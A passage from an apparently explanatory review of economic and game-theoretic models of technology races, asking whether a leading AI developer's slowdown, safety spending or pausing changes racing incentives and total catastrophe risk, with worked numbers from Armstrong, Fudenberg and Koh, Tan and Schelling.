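| 0 | 1.26 | 1.37 years | 22% | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 1.02 years | 36% | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.75 years | 52% | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.20 years | 94% | 0.31 |

When two firms are level, imitation makes each try less hard, since its rival will soon copy any success. But imitation also brings the firms level more often, and when they are level, both try to advance the technology. Some imitation therefore speeds up progress, but a lot of it slows progress down. A leader that lets its rival catch up, hoping to slow the whole field, could speed it up instead, unless imitation is so easy that neither firm has much reason to innovate.

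The full version allows larger leads, which a follower can erase with one success. If each innovation is small and competition is less than perfect, a follower's effort is roughly proportional to the gap, so a follower three steps behind tries about three times as hard as one a single step behind. A leader that slowed down and kept its lead small would therefore face a follower that tries less hard, the reverse of what happens in the races with stages.

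That depends on large gaps being as easy to close as small ones. In a variant by Aghion and his coauthors where larger gaps are harder to close, followers do less research, leaders and level firms do more, and firms spend less time level.

### Safe methods and long shots

Racers also choose how to do their research. As in a race to one prize, a follower may have reason to gamble.

Suppose the leader is three steps ahead and will advance one step in the next round. The follower can use a safe method that always gains one step, or a risky one that gains four steps a quarter of the time and otherwise nothing. Both gain one step on average. The safe method leaves the follower three steps behind. The risky method brings it level a quarter of the time and otherwise leaves it four steps behind, which may be hardly any worse than three. A leader with the same choice might expect to benefit little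 from a larger lead and suffer a lot from a smaller one, so it would choose the safe method.

Cabral's *R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance* (2003) gives conditions under which leaders choose safe technologies and followers risky ones. Cabral and Anderson's *Dynamic Competition with Choice of Variance*, published in a journal in 2007 as *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?*, finds the same pattern among patient players who are far enough ahead or behind. It also gives a condition under which both players take risks when neither is far ahead. One player then quickly becomes dominant.

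A follower may even choose a method that is worse on average. In Cabral's *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (2000), two firms with fixed budgets choose between two research paths. Firms on the same path succeed or fail together, so the gap between them can't change. Suppose the better path works 50 percent of the time and the worse path 40 percent. If the leader takes the better path and the follower takes the worse one, the follower gains a step on the leader with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 and loses one with probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. The gap grows on average, but the follower has a chance to close it.

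In equilibrium, both firms randomize when the paths are almost equally promising. A leader that is far enough ahead favors the better path, and its follower favors the worse one. Cabral compares this to a two-boat sailing race, in which the leader copies the other boat's course to protect its lead. With more than two boats, the best strategy is much less clear.

Andrews finds in *Two Ways to the Top* that cheaper long shots increase a follower's effort when the gap is large but reduce it when the gap is small. If a firm can always try a cheap long shot later, falling far behind hurts it less, and getting far ahead is worth less to its rival.

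In these models, a risky method is one whose results vary for the firm that uses it, not one that endangers other people. In a dangerous technology, long shots might also be less tested, which would give a follower far behind an extra reason to use unsafe methods. This is an inference, not a result of the models, and it would fail if the long shot were, say, an unusual design that often performs badly but is easy to check for safety.

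If the inference holds, a leader's slowdown could make the follower either less or more likely to gamble on less tested methods. The follower might have less need to gamble if a very large gap shrinks, but both might gamble if the gap closes completely. If the follower passes the leader, the formerly careful leader has a reason to try less tested methods itself.

### Recovering a surrendered lead

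In a step-by-step race, a leader that has fallen behind needs one success to draw level and another to move ahead. Without imitation, a firm in the simple version above that returns to full effort after losing its lead takes about 3.5 years on average to regain it. At an imitation rate of 1, the average falls to 3.1 years. At a rate of 5, the firm draws level in about ten weeks but takes 6.5 years on average to regain the lead, because firms do so little research when they are level.

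These figures assume that the former leader can copy its successor as easily as its successor copied it, but the new leader may be more secretive. Aghion and his coauthors found that a firm more than one step ahead would sometimes keep an innovation out of use so that followers could not learn from it. A careful developer that published its methods while ahead could therefore have much less to copy once it is behind than its rival did.

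A former leader could also buy access to the new technology, but only if the winner agreed to sell. In *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly"* (Salant, 1982), firms can transfer patent rights after the race, so the more efficient researcher wins the patent and an inefficient incumbent no longer has a reason to outspend it. Vickers adds that competition law would probably block a deal that created a monopoly.

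Experience can make a lost lead harder to recover. In the variant where larger gaps are harder to close, the rate of catching up is multiplied by *e*^(−*ξn*), where *n* is the number of steps behind and *ξ* sets how strongly distance matters. If *ξ* is 0.5, a follower one step behind catches up at 61 percent of the rate it would have without this effect, and a follower three steps behind at 22 percent. A leader might then lose one recoverable step during a short pause but lose the lead for good during a long one.

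But experience can also let a leader work less hard, and in Doraszelski's model the follower often works harder than the leader. Doraszelski gives the example of Celera Genomics, which started behind the publicly funded Human Genome Project and, by his account, beat it to a draft of the human genome in 2000. Neither the memoryless models nor those with stages explain such a comeback.

A new generation of technology can also erase old advantages. In Reinganum's *Innovation and Industry Evolution* (1985), each innovation makes the previous one obsolete, and the winning firm holds a monopoly until a challenger replaces it. The incumbent invests less than each challenger, and a former incumbent becomes a challenger like any other. With five equally capable firms, a former incumbent would have slightly better than a one in five chance of winning the next generation. A leader that slowed down would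 give up a position it was likely to lose soon anyway, although it would be unlikely to regain it in the next round.

AI developers probably start over less than this with each generation. Even a developer that trains a new model from scratch keeps its computers, its staff and the AI tools that help build the next system. A leader that paused but kept improving these would be more likely to recover than one that let them fall behind.

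## Theory: how the size of a lead changes the safety racers choose

In a dangerous race, a racer can speed up by working harder or by skipping precautions. Several models include the second option, so each racer trades safety against its chance of winning. In most of them, a larger lead makes the race safer, because the leader can take more precautions and still be likely to win. The main exception is a race in which the follower is desperate enough to gamble.

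### A lead as a budget for safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modeled teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows teams down, so a team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

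A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds safely. The number *e* is called enmity. When *e* is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by choosing a level just below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to the follower, since that is its chance of avoiding a disaster. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The follower therefore does not try to overtake as long as

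(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − Δ, which means *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader wants to win as safely as it can, so it chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, or full safety if its lead Δ is at least *e*.

With an enmity of 0.6 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. (A lead of 1 equals the capability a team gives up by going from no safety to full safety.) If the leader had slowed down earlier and its lead had shrunk to 0.2, it would choose a safety level of only 0.33, and the chance of disaster would be 67 percent. If the teams were level, neither would take any precautions. A leader that gives up ground early and learns nothing from it therefore takes fewer precautions at the end, because its lead is smaller when it chooses its safety level.

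### Enmity, information and the number of teams

Lower enmity has the same effect as a larger lead. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses this model to study a promise by every developer to donate part of any enormous profits from AI. Because the winner keeps less, losing matters less to each team. In the example above, suppose the winner must donate half of its prize, and each team regards the donation as 20 percent as bad as a disaster. Effective enmity falls from 0.6 to 0.33, and the leader's safety rises from 0.5 to 0.9 with the same lead.

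Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and some maximum. With a maximum of 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
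| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The race is safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. When they know everyone's capability, the danger comes from close races, which become more common as teams are added. The average capability gap between the top two teams falls from 0.67 with two teams to 0.33 with five. When each team knows only its own capability, the danger is that a weak team wins. Extra teams can then make the race slightly safer if capability matters much more than corner-cutting, because a weak team is less likely to beat many rivals.

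Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that more competitors make a race more dangerous. In their model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry spends more of them on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

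The memoryless patent race helps explain why. Working 1 percent faster raises a firm's chance of winning by about 0.5 percent if it has one equal rival, and by about 0.8 percent if it has four.

When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though each expects achieving AGI to do more harm than good. In a summary from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the economists work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Giving every firm more resources can make AGI safer below that critical level and more dangerous above it.

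These results are about the number of firms, not the gap between them. But a leader's slowdown could have an effect similar to adding firms if it brought several distant followers back into contention. However, the economists also find that if one firm can credibly commit to slowing down and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down too. That would make restraint more effective than it is in Armstrong's model, where a smaller lead only makes the teams less careful.

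### Leads that do not guarantee victory

In Armstrong's model, the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states for a dangerous military technology. A parameter called decisiveness sets how much the scores affect who wins. A state whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins 52 percent of the time if decisiveness is 1, 73 percent if it is 10, and 99 percent if it is 50.

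If both states know each other's capabilities, a larger gap generally makes the race safer. A state that is far behind gains little by cutting corners because it would probably lose anyway, so the leader has less reason to cut corners too. When decisiveness is very high, the leader's safety approaches Armstrong's Δ/*e*. If the outcome depends almost entirely on luck, both states choose full safety even when they are level, so losing a lead does not reduce safety.

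Emery-Xu and colleagues associate low decisiveness with early research, when nobody knows what will work, and high decisiveness with the final stages. This might suggest that a leader should slow down early, when a lead matters least. But the race in their model happens only once, so we can't tell from it whether a lead lost early would still be missing in the more dangerous final stage.

A state that knows only its own capability cannot respond to the gap between itself and its rival, so it takes more precautions if it is strong and fewer if it is weak. A leader that slowed down in secret might therefore become less careful. In one set of simulations, making capabilities public makes the race safer when decisiveness is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is higher. Learning that the gap is large makes the race safer, but learning that it is small leads both states to take fewer precautions,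 and in a decisive race the second effect outweighs the first.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the race for long-range missiles to illustrate the danger of private information. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles rapidly. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. The example shows that a country can race because it wrongly thinks it is behind. It is weaker evidence about safety, because the number of missiles does not measure how carefully either side built them.

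Most of these results assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. When the loser's precautions also matter, both states choose less safety, because part of the benefit of each state's care goes to its rival. If neither state knows anything about capabilities, enmity is 0.9, and both states' precautions count equally, each state chooses 55 percent of the safety it would choose if only the winner's precautions counted, unless it would still choose full safety. A leader that expects a careless follower to finish anyway may therefore become less careful too.

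### Followers that gamble

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that a larger lead can also make a race more dangerous. In their model, two states gain knowledge over time and decide in each period whether to deploy a technology or wait until they understand it better. A state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or a weaker one that is safer because the state understands it well. The follower has only the weaker version and understands it less well than the leader does.

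In a simplified example, a follower is sure to lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it has a 20 percent chance of winning, a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster, and a 60 percent chance of losing without a disaster. The follower values winning at 0, losing at −*e* and a disaster at −1. Deploying therefore has an expected value of −0.2 − 0.6*e*, while waiting has a value of −*e*, so the follower gambles if *e* is greater than 0.5.

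Now suppose the follower catches up and can deploy an equally powerful version with only a 2 percent chance of disaster. Both states may then be willing to deploy it, because each otherwise has an even chance of losing. How closing the gap changes total risk depends on enmity:

- If enmity is 0.4, the distant follower waits, but both states deploy once they are level. Closing the gap raises total risk.
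- If enmity is 0.7, the distant follower gambles on the version with a 20 percent chance of disaster. Closing the gap lowers total risk, because the follower can then use the safer version.

Stafford and colleagues prove a more general version of this result. When the safer version carries little risk and certain other conditions hold, the danger depends on enmity multiplied by the chance that deploying the weaker version ends the race, through either victory or disaster. If this product is very low, neither state takes any risk. At middle values a level race is more dangerous, and at high values a race with a gap is more dangerous.

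The effect of a slowdown can therefore depend on how much the gap narrows. A follower that is very far behind may not try to win at all. As it gets closer, it may become capable enough to try, but only by taking risks, and the leader may then take more risks itself to finish before the follower causes a disaster. If the follower catches up, both may become more careful. A leader that expects to give up only part of its lead has little reason to assume that a smaller gap is safer.

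The leader's safety research can also backfire. In one of their examples, with an enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if its chance of causing a disaster is below about 17 percent. Above about 20 percent, neither deploys anything while one is behind, and they deploy only the safer version if they draw level. A leader that spent its pause reducing this risk from 21 to 16 percent and then shared the method could increase total risk, because both states would start deploying the more powerful version. A much larger reduction would still make the race safer. These figures describe the safest equilibrium in each case, so the outcome between real states might be less safe.

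The gap also affects whether rivals can make a deal. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, consider a deal in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. They find that when being ahead is very valuable, the rivals can avoid a race only if the gap is moderate.

### When waiting does not prevent a catastrophe

A larger shared catastrophe might seem to give everyone a stronger reason to wait. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it does not if a rival would deploy anyway. Two players can each deploy AGI at a cost of *I*. It is safe with probability π, in which case the first to deploy gets a prize of *V* and the other gets nothing. If it is unsafe, both lose *D*. The expected payoffs are

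deploying first: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

following: −(1 − π)*D*.

The possible catastrophe lowers both payoffs by the same amount, so deploying first is better whenever π*V* is greater than *I*, however large *D* is. If π is 0.8, *I* is 10 and *D* is 500, a player will deploy once the prize exceeds 12.5, although deployment has a positive expected value only above 137.5. Tan calls the range between these two numbers the "suicide region". Doubling *D* raises the upper limit to 262.5 but leaves the lower one unchanged.

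This result depends on Tan's assumption that when one player waits, its rival deploys immediately with the same level of safety. The follower therefore faces the same chance of catastrophe as the leader. If waiting meant that nobody deployed for a year, the two payoffs would no longer include the same risk.

Tan accepts that a leader can wait if reliable monitoring shows that its rival won't be able to deploy for a long time. In the model, the chance of failure falls exponentially with time spent on safety research. If it falls by about 5 percent a month, a verified lead of 12 months lets the leader reduce the chance of failure from 20 to 11 percent. The prize needed to justify deployment then falls from 137.5 to about 73. Restraint is therefore valuable while the lead lasts, but a leader that lets its rival get close returns to the suicide region. Monitoring can also increase the danger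 near the finish, because a follower that learns the leader is about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system first.

A player that thinks it is more careful than its rival has another reason to hurry. In the same example, if it believes that its AGI would be safe 80 percent of the time and its rival's only 70 percent, it expects deploying first to prevent an expected loss of 50. That is more than the cost of deployment, so the player would deploy even if the prize were worth nothing. If the belief is correct and the rival is about to deploy, deploying first reduces the risk. But if both players believe they are the safer one, both hurry, even though at least one is wrong.

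### When a state prefers to pause alone

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* reaches a more hopeful conclusion because its model lets a state that pauses still win. Each of two states chooses either to race, which carries a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if that state wins, or to pause, which carries none. Pausing works like a handicap of 0.15 on the same kind of capability scale as Armstrong's, rather than a complete stop, so a state with a large enough lead will probably win despite it.

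The table gives results from the model's formulas for a race in which the winner takes everything and luck has a modest effect. Each cost is a multiple of the value of winning safely. If both states race, total risk is always 15 percent.

| Lead | Cost of catastrophe above which the leader pauses even if the follower races | Cost above which the follower pauses if the leader does | Total risk if only the leader pauses |
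|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.9 | 1.6 | 12.3% |
| 0.1 | 4.3 | 2.8 | 9.3% |
| 0.2 | 1.4 | 3.6 | 5.7% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 3.9 | 2.7% |

A larger lead makes the leader more willing to pause and the follower less willing to join it. Suppose a catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good. When the states are level, each does best to copy the other, as in Grace's game at a 50 percent risk, so both may pause or both may race. When one leads by 0.2, it pauses whatever the follower does, and the follower races. The lead therefore rules out a joint pause, but it also prevents both states from racing.

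In this model, a leader that pauses alone always lowers total risk. This result relies on the strong assumption that the follower is no more dangerous than the leader would have been. Suppose instead that the follower skips many precautions, which makes it faster but means it would cause a catastrophe 40 percent of the time. The leader's pause would then raise total risk from 24 to 29 percent if its lead were 0.3, but lower it from 16 to 5 percent if its lead were 0.6. At a lead of about 0.4, the pause would leave total risk unchanged.

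This is the clearest case in these models for making restraint depend on the size of the lead, although the numbers are only illustrative. The 15 percent figure is a judgment based on surveys of AI researchers. Two of the paper's authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence, but readers can check the formulas for themselves.

The two papers disagree mainly about whether a cautious leader can still affect the outcome. In Tan's main case, the rival deploys at once and the leader's caution achieves nothing. In the model with a pause, the leader may still win safely. Tan describes the final moments of a close race, while the model with a pause better describes a race with a substantial gap.

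### Racers that copy each other

The models above assume that racers calculate their best strategy. In evolutionary models, racers instead tend to adopt whichever strategy is doing well. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) simulates developers that either always follow safety precautions or never do. Unsafe developers are faster but may cause a disaster that wipes out their own gains.

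When the final prize is close and matters far more than earlier profits, the outcome depends on how much faster unsafe development is. Suppose it is 1.5 times as fast. When the chance of disaster is above 33 percent, developers would earn more as a group if all were safe. But unsafe development tends to spread unless that chance is above 78 percent, because an unsafe developer that competes with a safe one takes the whole prize. Between 33 and 78 percent, developers therefore tend to choose unsafe development even though it leaves them worse off as a group.

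Cimpeanu and colleagues then change who competes with whom. If every developer has the same number of competitors, the results hardly change. But if a few developers compete with many others while most compete with only a few, unsafe development becomes less common in almost every case. They suggest regulators could influence the whole population by focusing on a small number of developers.

The inequality here is in companies' connections, not their capability. A leading company may also be the best connected, so its restraint might spread by example. But the simulations do not show what happens when a company slows down and loses its lead. The model also leaves out a rival's ability to endanger everyone, because a disaster harms only the developers that took the risk.

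### What happens when the rival can respond

Most of these models cannot show how a rival would respond to a slowdown. Armstrong's teams and Emery-Xu's states choose their safety once, after the gap is fixed. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* has the same limitation, but expects that in a longer game, a state would pause only until getting ahead of its rival became worth more than extra safety. The developers in Cimpeanu's simulations follow one strategy throughout each race. Stafford's states can wait and learn, but both gain knowledge at the same fixed rate, so neither can slow its research. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, firms can change speed, pause or resume at any date.

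Suppose we add an earlier step to Armstrong's race, in which the leader gives up 0.1 of its 0.3 lead to develop a safety method. The method lets it raise its safety by *r* without slowing down further, which helps it as much as *r* of extra capability would. With an enmity of 0.6, the leader's final safety is (0.2 + *r*)/0.6, compared with 0.5 if it had not slowed down. The slowdown therefore improves safety only if *r* is greater than 0.1.

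If the follower responds by gaining another 0.1, *r* must be greater than 0.2. If the follower relaxes and loses 0.05, *r* only has to be greater than 0.05. The same slowdown could therefore raise or lower total risk depending on how the follower responds, which the original model leaves out.

If the leader shares its safety method, both teams can go faster at any given level of safety, so the contest between them does not change. The leader's final safety is 0.2/0.6, or 0.33, unless the method alone provides more than that. The follower uses the leader's safety research to go faster, and the leader must do the same to stay in front. The result was the opposite in Grace's spreadsheet model because the opponent already spent everything on capability and had no precautions to cut. Whether a leader should share its safety work therefore depends partly on whether its rival would add it to existing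 precautions or use it to replace them.

| Model | Effect of a bigger lead on total risk | Assumption responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Lowers it when capabilities are known | The leader can spend its lead on safety and still win |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Generally lowers it when capabilities are known, but matters little if luck dominates | Cutting corners helps most in a close, decisive race |
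| Stafford and colleagues | Lowers it if the follower gives up, raises it if the follower gambles | A follower's technology is less well understood |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Result concerns the number of firms: more firms raise risk | Firms divide limited resources between speed and safety |
| Tan | Lowers it if the leader can verify its lead | Waiting helps only while the rival cannot deploy |
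| *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* | Lowers it if the leader pauses | A pausing leader can still win, and the follower is no more dangerous than a racing leader |
| Cimpeanu and colleagues | Result concerns connections: unequal connections reduce unsafe development | Developers copy successful competitors |

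## Theory: when a leader's pause leads its rival to stop as well

If a follower can see the leader slow down and change its own speed in response, a pause may lead both to hold back. Fudenberg and Koh work out when this happens between two firms that care only about profit. The race in their model has no finish line. Each firm earns money from the capability it already has, and a disaster would permanently end both firms' profits.

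### Two firms and a safety line

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). Its capability is the total of its past progress, and the more capable firm sets the frontier. The safety line marks, on the same scale, the most capable system that safety research and institutions can handle. It rises at a constant rate *g*, between 0 and 1.

There is no danger while the frontier is on or below the line. Above the line there is a hazard, which stays the same or grows as the frontier moves higher. All of the danger is what Gan calls state hazard, so a leader that pauses above the line remains dangerous until safety catches up.

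A firm with capability *A*, whose rival has capability *B*, earns profit at the rate

*e*^(*αA* − *βB*).

*α* sets how much a firm's own progress raises its profit, and *β* sets how much its rival's progress lowers it. Fudenberg and Koh assume that *α* is larger, so both firms earn more if they advance equally. In one of their examples, *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is 0.5. A firm that gains 0.1 in capability then earns 22 percent more, while its rival earns about 10 percent less. The firms discount future profits at a rate of 3 per unit of time. The units are arbitrary, so the example gives no calendar dates.

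Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behavior. In one, both firms always race. In the other, which they call pacing, firms that are level on the safety line advance together at speed *g* without crossing it. A firm that is behind races until it catches up, and the leader chooses whether to wait.

### How much danger makes firms hold back

The hazard can change during a race, so Fudenberg and Koh summarize it in one number, the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would make a race from the safety line worth as much to the firms as it is under the actual hazard. Whether firms race or pace depends on how the effective hazard compares with two cutoffs.

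| Effective hazard | In the example | What can happen in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Below 0.5 | Both firms race, and lasting joint pacing is impossible |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1.0 | Both firms race, or both pace |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Above 1.0 | Pacing remains an equilibrium, and permanent racing does not |

The cutoffs are easiest to understand if the hazard is constant. When both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). If the hazard is lower than that, then to them the extra growth is worth the danger, and either firm can do better by leaving the safety line, no matter how its rival responds.

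The upper cutoff comes from the case where the rival will race whatever the leader does. The rival's progress harms the leader equally whether or not the leader races, so the leader's only gain from racing is that its profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)*α*. If the hazard exceeds this amount, the leader is better off staying on the safety line for as long as it is ahead, even if its rival will never join it.

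A rival's response therefore matters most between the cutoffs, where both firms earn more if both pace, but neither can bring this about alone. This range is (1 − *g*)*β* wide, so it is wider when each firm's progress does more harm to the other's profits.

Some AI executives have described their own position this way. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and he replied, "I think so." Amodei agreed, but thought such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. These answers are weak evidence, because an executive who intended to race could have given them too.

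Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in the example, the cutoffs fall from 0.5 and 1.0 to 0.1 and 0.2, because firms on the safety line give up less growth. The effective hazard may also fall, because a racing frontier moves ahead of safety more slowly, but it never falls by a larger proportion than the cutoffs do. If the hazard grows during a race, pacing is also easier to sustain when firms are patient, because they give more weight to the dangerous later stages.

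### A small leader on the safety line

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the middle range with an effective hazard of 0.9. The leader is on the safety line with a capability of 0.20, and the follower has a capability of 0.10. If the leader slows to the speed of safety while the follower races, the gap closes in 0.2 units of time. The value of slowing depends on what the follower does after catching up.

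| Leader's choice | Follower after drawing level | Value to the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Races at once | Never draws level | 0.3448 |
| Slows down | Paces | 0.370 |
| Slows down | Keeps racing | 0.3396 |

Each value is total expected profit, discounted and divided by the leader's initial rate of profit. The leader earns 0.1504 while the follower catches up, and discounting reduces everything after that to 0.5488 of its full value. If both then pace themselves jointly, the later period is worth 0.4 before this discounting, and the leader's total is 0.1504 + 0.5488 × 0.4 = 0.370. If they race again, the later period is worth 0.3448 and the total is 0.3396. A leader that expects its rival to keep racing therefore does not slow down, because it would give up its lead for only a short safe period.

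A leader that slows down could lose about a fifth as much as it could gain. On these numbers, it should slow down if it thinks the follower is more than 17 percent likely to pace after catching up.

The leader can't learn which kind of follower it faces until its lead is gone. Even a follower that intends to pace races at first, because the leader would be less willing to wait for a slower follower. So a rival that keeps racing when the leader slows down may still be willing to cooperate.

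A larger lead makes this leader less willing to slow down. The longer the follower takes to catch up, the longer its progress reduces the leader's profits before joint pacing can begin. With a lead of more than about 0.29, racing forever is worth more to the leader than slowing immediately, even if the follower would certainly pace later. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* reaches the opposite result, that a larger lead makes a pause more attractive, because the leader may still win the prize. In this model there is no prize, and the leader has to give up its advantage before both firms can pace. But above the upper cutoff, a leader on the safety line slows down however large its lead is.

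### When the frontier is already far past safety

Restraint is also harder to start late. If the hazard is 0.9 everywhere above the line and the other numbers stay the same, two firms that are level will pause only when the frontier is within about 0.062 of safety. From that distance, safety takes 0.12 units of time to catch up, with an 11 percent chance of disaster during the wait.

Beyond this distance, both firms race forever. If they paused, they would have to give up growth for longer and live with the danger in the meantime, so they prefer to collect rising profits until the disaster. The disaster is certain to come eventually, but the firms discount the distant future and count only their own lost profits. A firm with a lead has even less reason to pause, because it would also lose the lead.

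If the hazard instead rises gradually from zero, a leader slightly above the line may race a little further and then pause, so a burst of speed does not rule out later restraint. But the model does not support a plan to race far ahead of safety and slow down at the end, because by then a profit-seeking leader may no longer want to slow down.

### Why the leader must be willing to race again

Once both firms are pacing, each might be tempted to start racing. With a constant hazard of 0.9, pacing is worth 0.400 to each firm. Racing is worth 0.417 to a firm whose rival keeps pacing whatever happens, but only 0.345 if the rival immediately races too. A firm that will pace unconditionally therefore gives its rival a reason to race, whereas the prospect of an immediate response makes pacing the better choice.

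Fudenberg and Koh prove that the threat of racing forever can sustain pacing permanently under a wide range of profit functions, provided the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff. Both firms pace until one departs from the safety line, and then both race forever. This works if and only if each firm would always rather keep pacing than have both race. The threat is credible because racing is the best response to a rival that races.

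Above the upper cutoff, the threat to retaliate would not be credible, but it is also unnecessary, because a firm on the safety line would be worse off racing ahead even if its rival never retaliated.

Racing forever after a single departure is a severe punishment, and it leaves no room for a mistake or a misread signal. The main pacing strategy is more forgiving. If one firm gets ahead while the frontier is still close enough to safety, that firm can wait for the other to catch up, and then both pace again.

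### Progress that the rival cannot see

The threat also depends on noticing a departure quickly, so a lag in seeing internal progress weakens it. Fudenberg and Koh assume a fixed lag between building a model and deploying it. If one firm secretly races and the other responds only after the lag, their formula gives these values at a constant hazard of 0.9:

| Lag | Secret lead when the rival notices | Value of breaking away | Value of pacing |
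|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.345 | 0.400 |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.377 | 0.400 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.395 | 0.400 |
| 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.410 | 0.400 |

Firms can no longer pace jointly once the lag exceeds about 0.61. At a hazard of 0.6, they can do so only up to a lag of about 0.09, because racing is less dangerous and therefore more tempting. When the hazard is above the upper cutoff, they can pace jointly at any lag.

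Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress. They suggest outside evaluators who work inside the companies, such as those from METR, which assesses the risks of AI models. Secrecy may be more dangerous than it is in their model, where a hidden system brings neither profit nor danger until its owner deploys it. A real developer might already be using such a system in its own research.

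In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops can never restart, and all the danger is step hazard, which ends once both firms have stopped. If each firm sees the other's decisions immediately and knows that the other is rational, both always stop by a definite point. At that point, a firm racing alone would choose to stop, so either firm can stop first, knowing that the other will follow.

Delay and distrust weaken this reasoning. Suppose each firm thinks that the other might be a type that never stops. In Fudenberg and Koh's numerical example, a firm that stops first benefits only if it gives its rival at least the following chance of being rational:

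| Average time before the rival notices the stop | Chance needed |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| 1 unit | 11% |
| 4 units | 30% |

If the average delay is above 15 units, stopping first never leaves the leader better off than racing when the rival races until it notices the pause, however rational that rival is. The required chances in the table are low mainly because the hazard in this example is so high that racing is worth very little.

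Faster monitoring can also do harm when the firms plan to stop on the same date. Each may be tempted to keep going until it confirms that the other has stopped, and faster news strengthens that temptation. Suppose each firm gives the other about an 8 percent chance of being rational. If news of a stop takes more than 2.3 units of time on average, they can agree to stop together. If it takes less than about 0.56, it can be worthwhile for one to stop first. Between those values neither arrangement works, and both race until disaster. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore end a working agreement.

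### First steps and what they reveal

In Fudenberg and Koh's main model, the leader's restraint works by letting the follower catch up. It is not a signal, because both firms already know the danger and each other's payoffs. But when racing and pacing are both possible, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do, and a visible first step might change those expectations.

The economist Thomas Schelling studied such steps during the Cold War. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he describes tacit bargaining, in which rivals reach an understanding even though they cannot or will not communicate fully. *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, an essay from the same year (Schelling, 2005), applies the idea to weapons. One side might hold back without a treaty, and keep doing so only as long as the other does something comparable. *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control* (2011)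 distinguishes this from coercion, because the outcome requires both sides to take part voluntarily.

Schelling argued that the limits in such an understanding should be simple, obvious, and based on differences of kind rather than degree, so that each side can recognize what the other is doing. A complete halt to nuclear tests would be more durable than a halt to tests of certain sizes at certain altitudes, since the two sides would be unlikely to choose the same exceptions.

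This is a problem for pacing, which is a matter of degree. In the model, both firms can see the safety line and tell whether the other has crossed it. Real developers disagree about how much capability is safe, so one that sincerely believes it is pacing might appear to its rival to be racing. A halt to one kind of training would be easier to recognize than a 20 percent reduction in speed, although it would match the pace of safety progress less closely.

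A first step can also make the leader look weak. Schelling points out that a concession changes an opponent's estimate of how firm the other side is, and the opponent may see the concession as capitulation. Proposing a bargain can also make a side look too eager for one. A history of successful small bargains reduces this problem because it gives each side reason to expect the other to reciprocate.

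Small steps limit the loss if the other side cheats. Schelling imagines two people who each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever gives first may lose a million dollars if the other cheats. If they instead take turns making many small payments, neither risks more than one payment.

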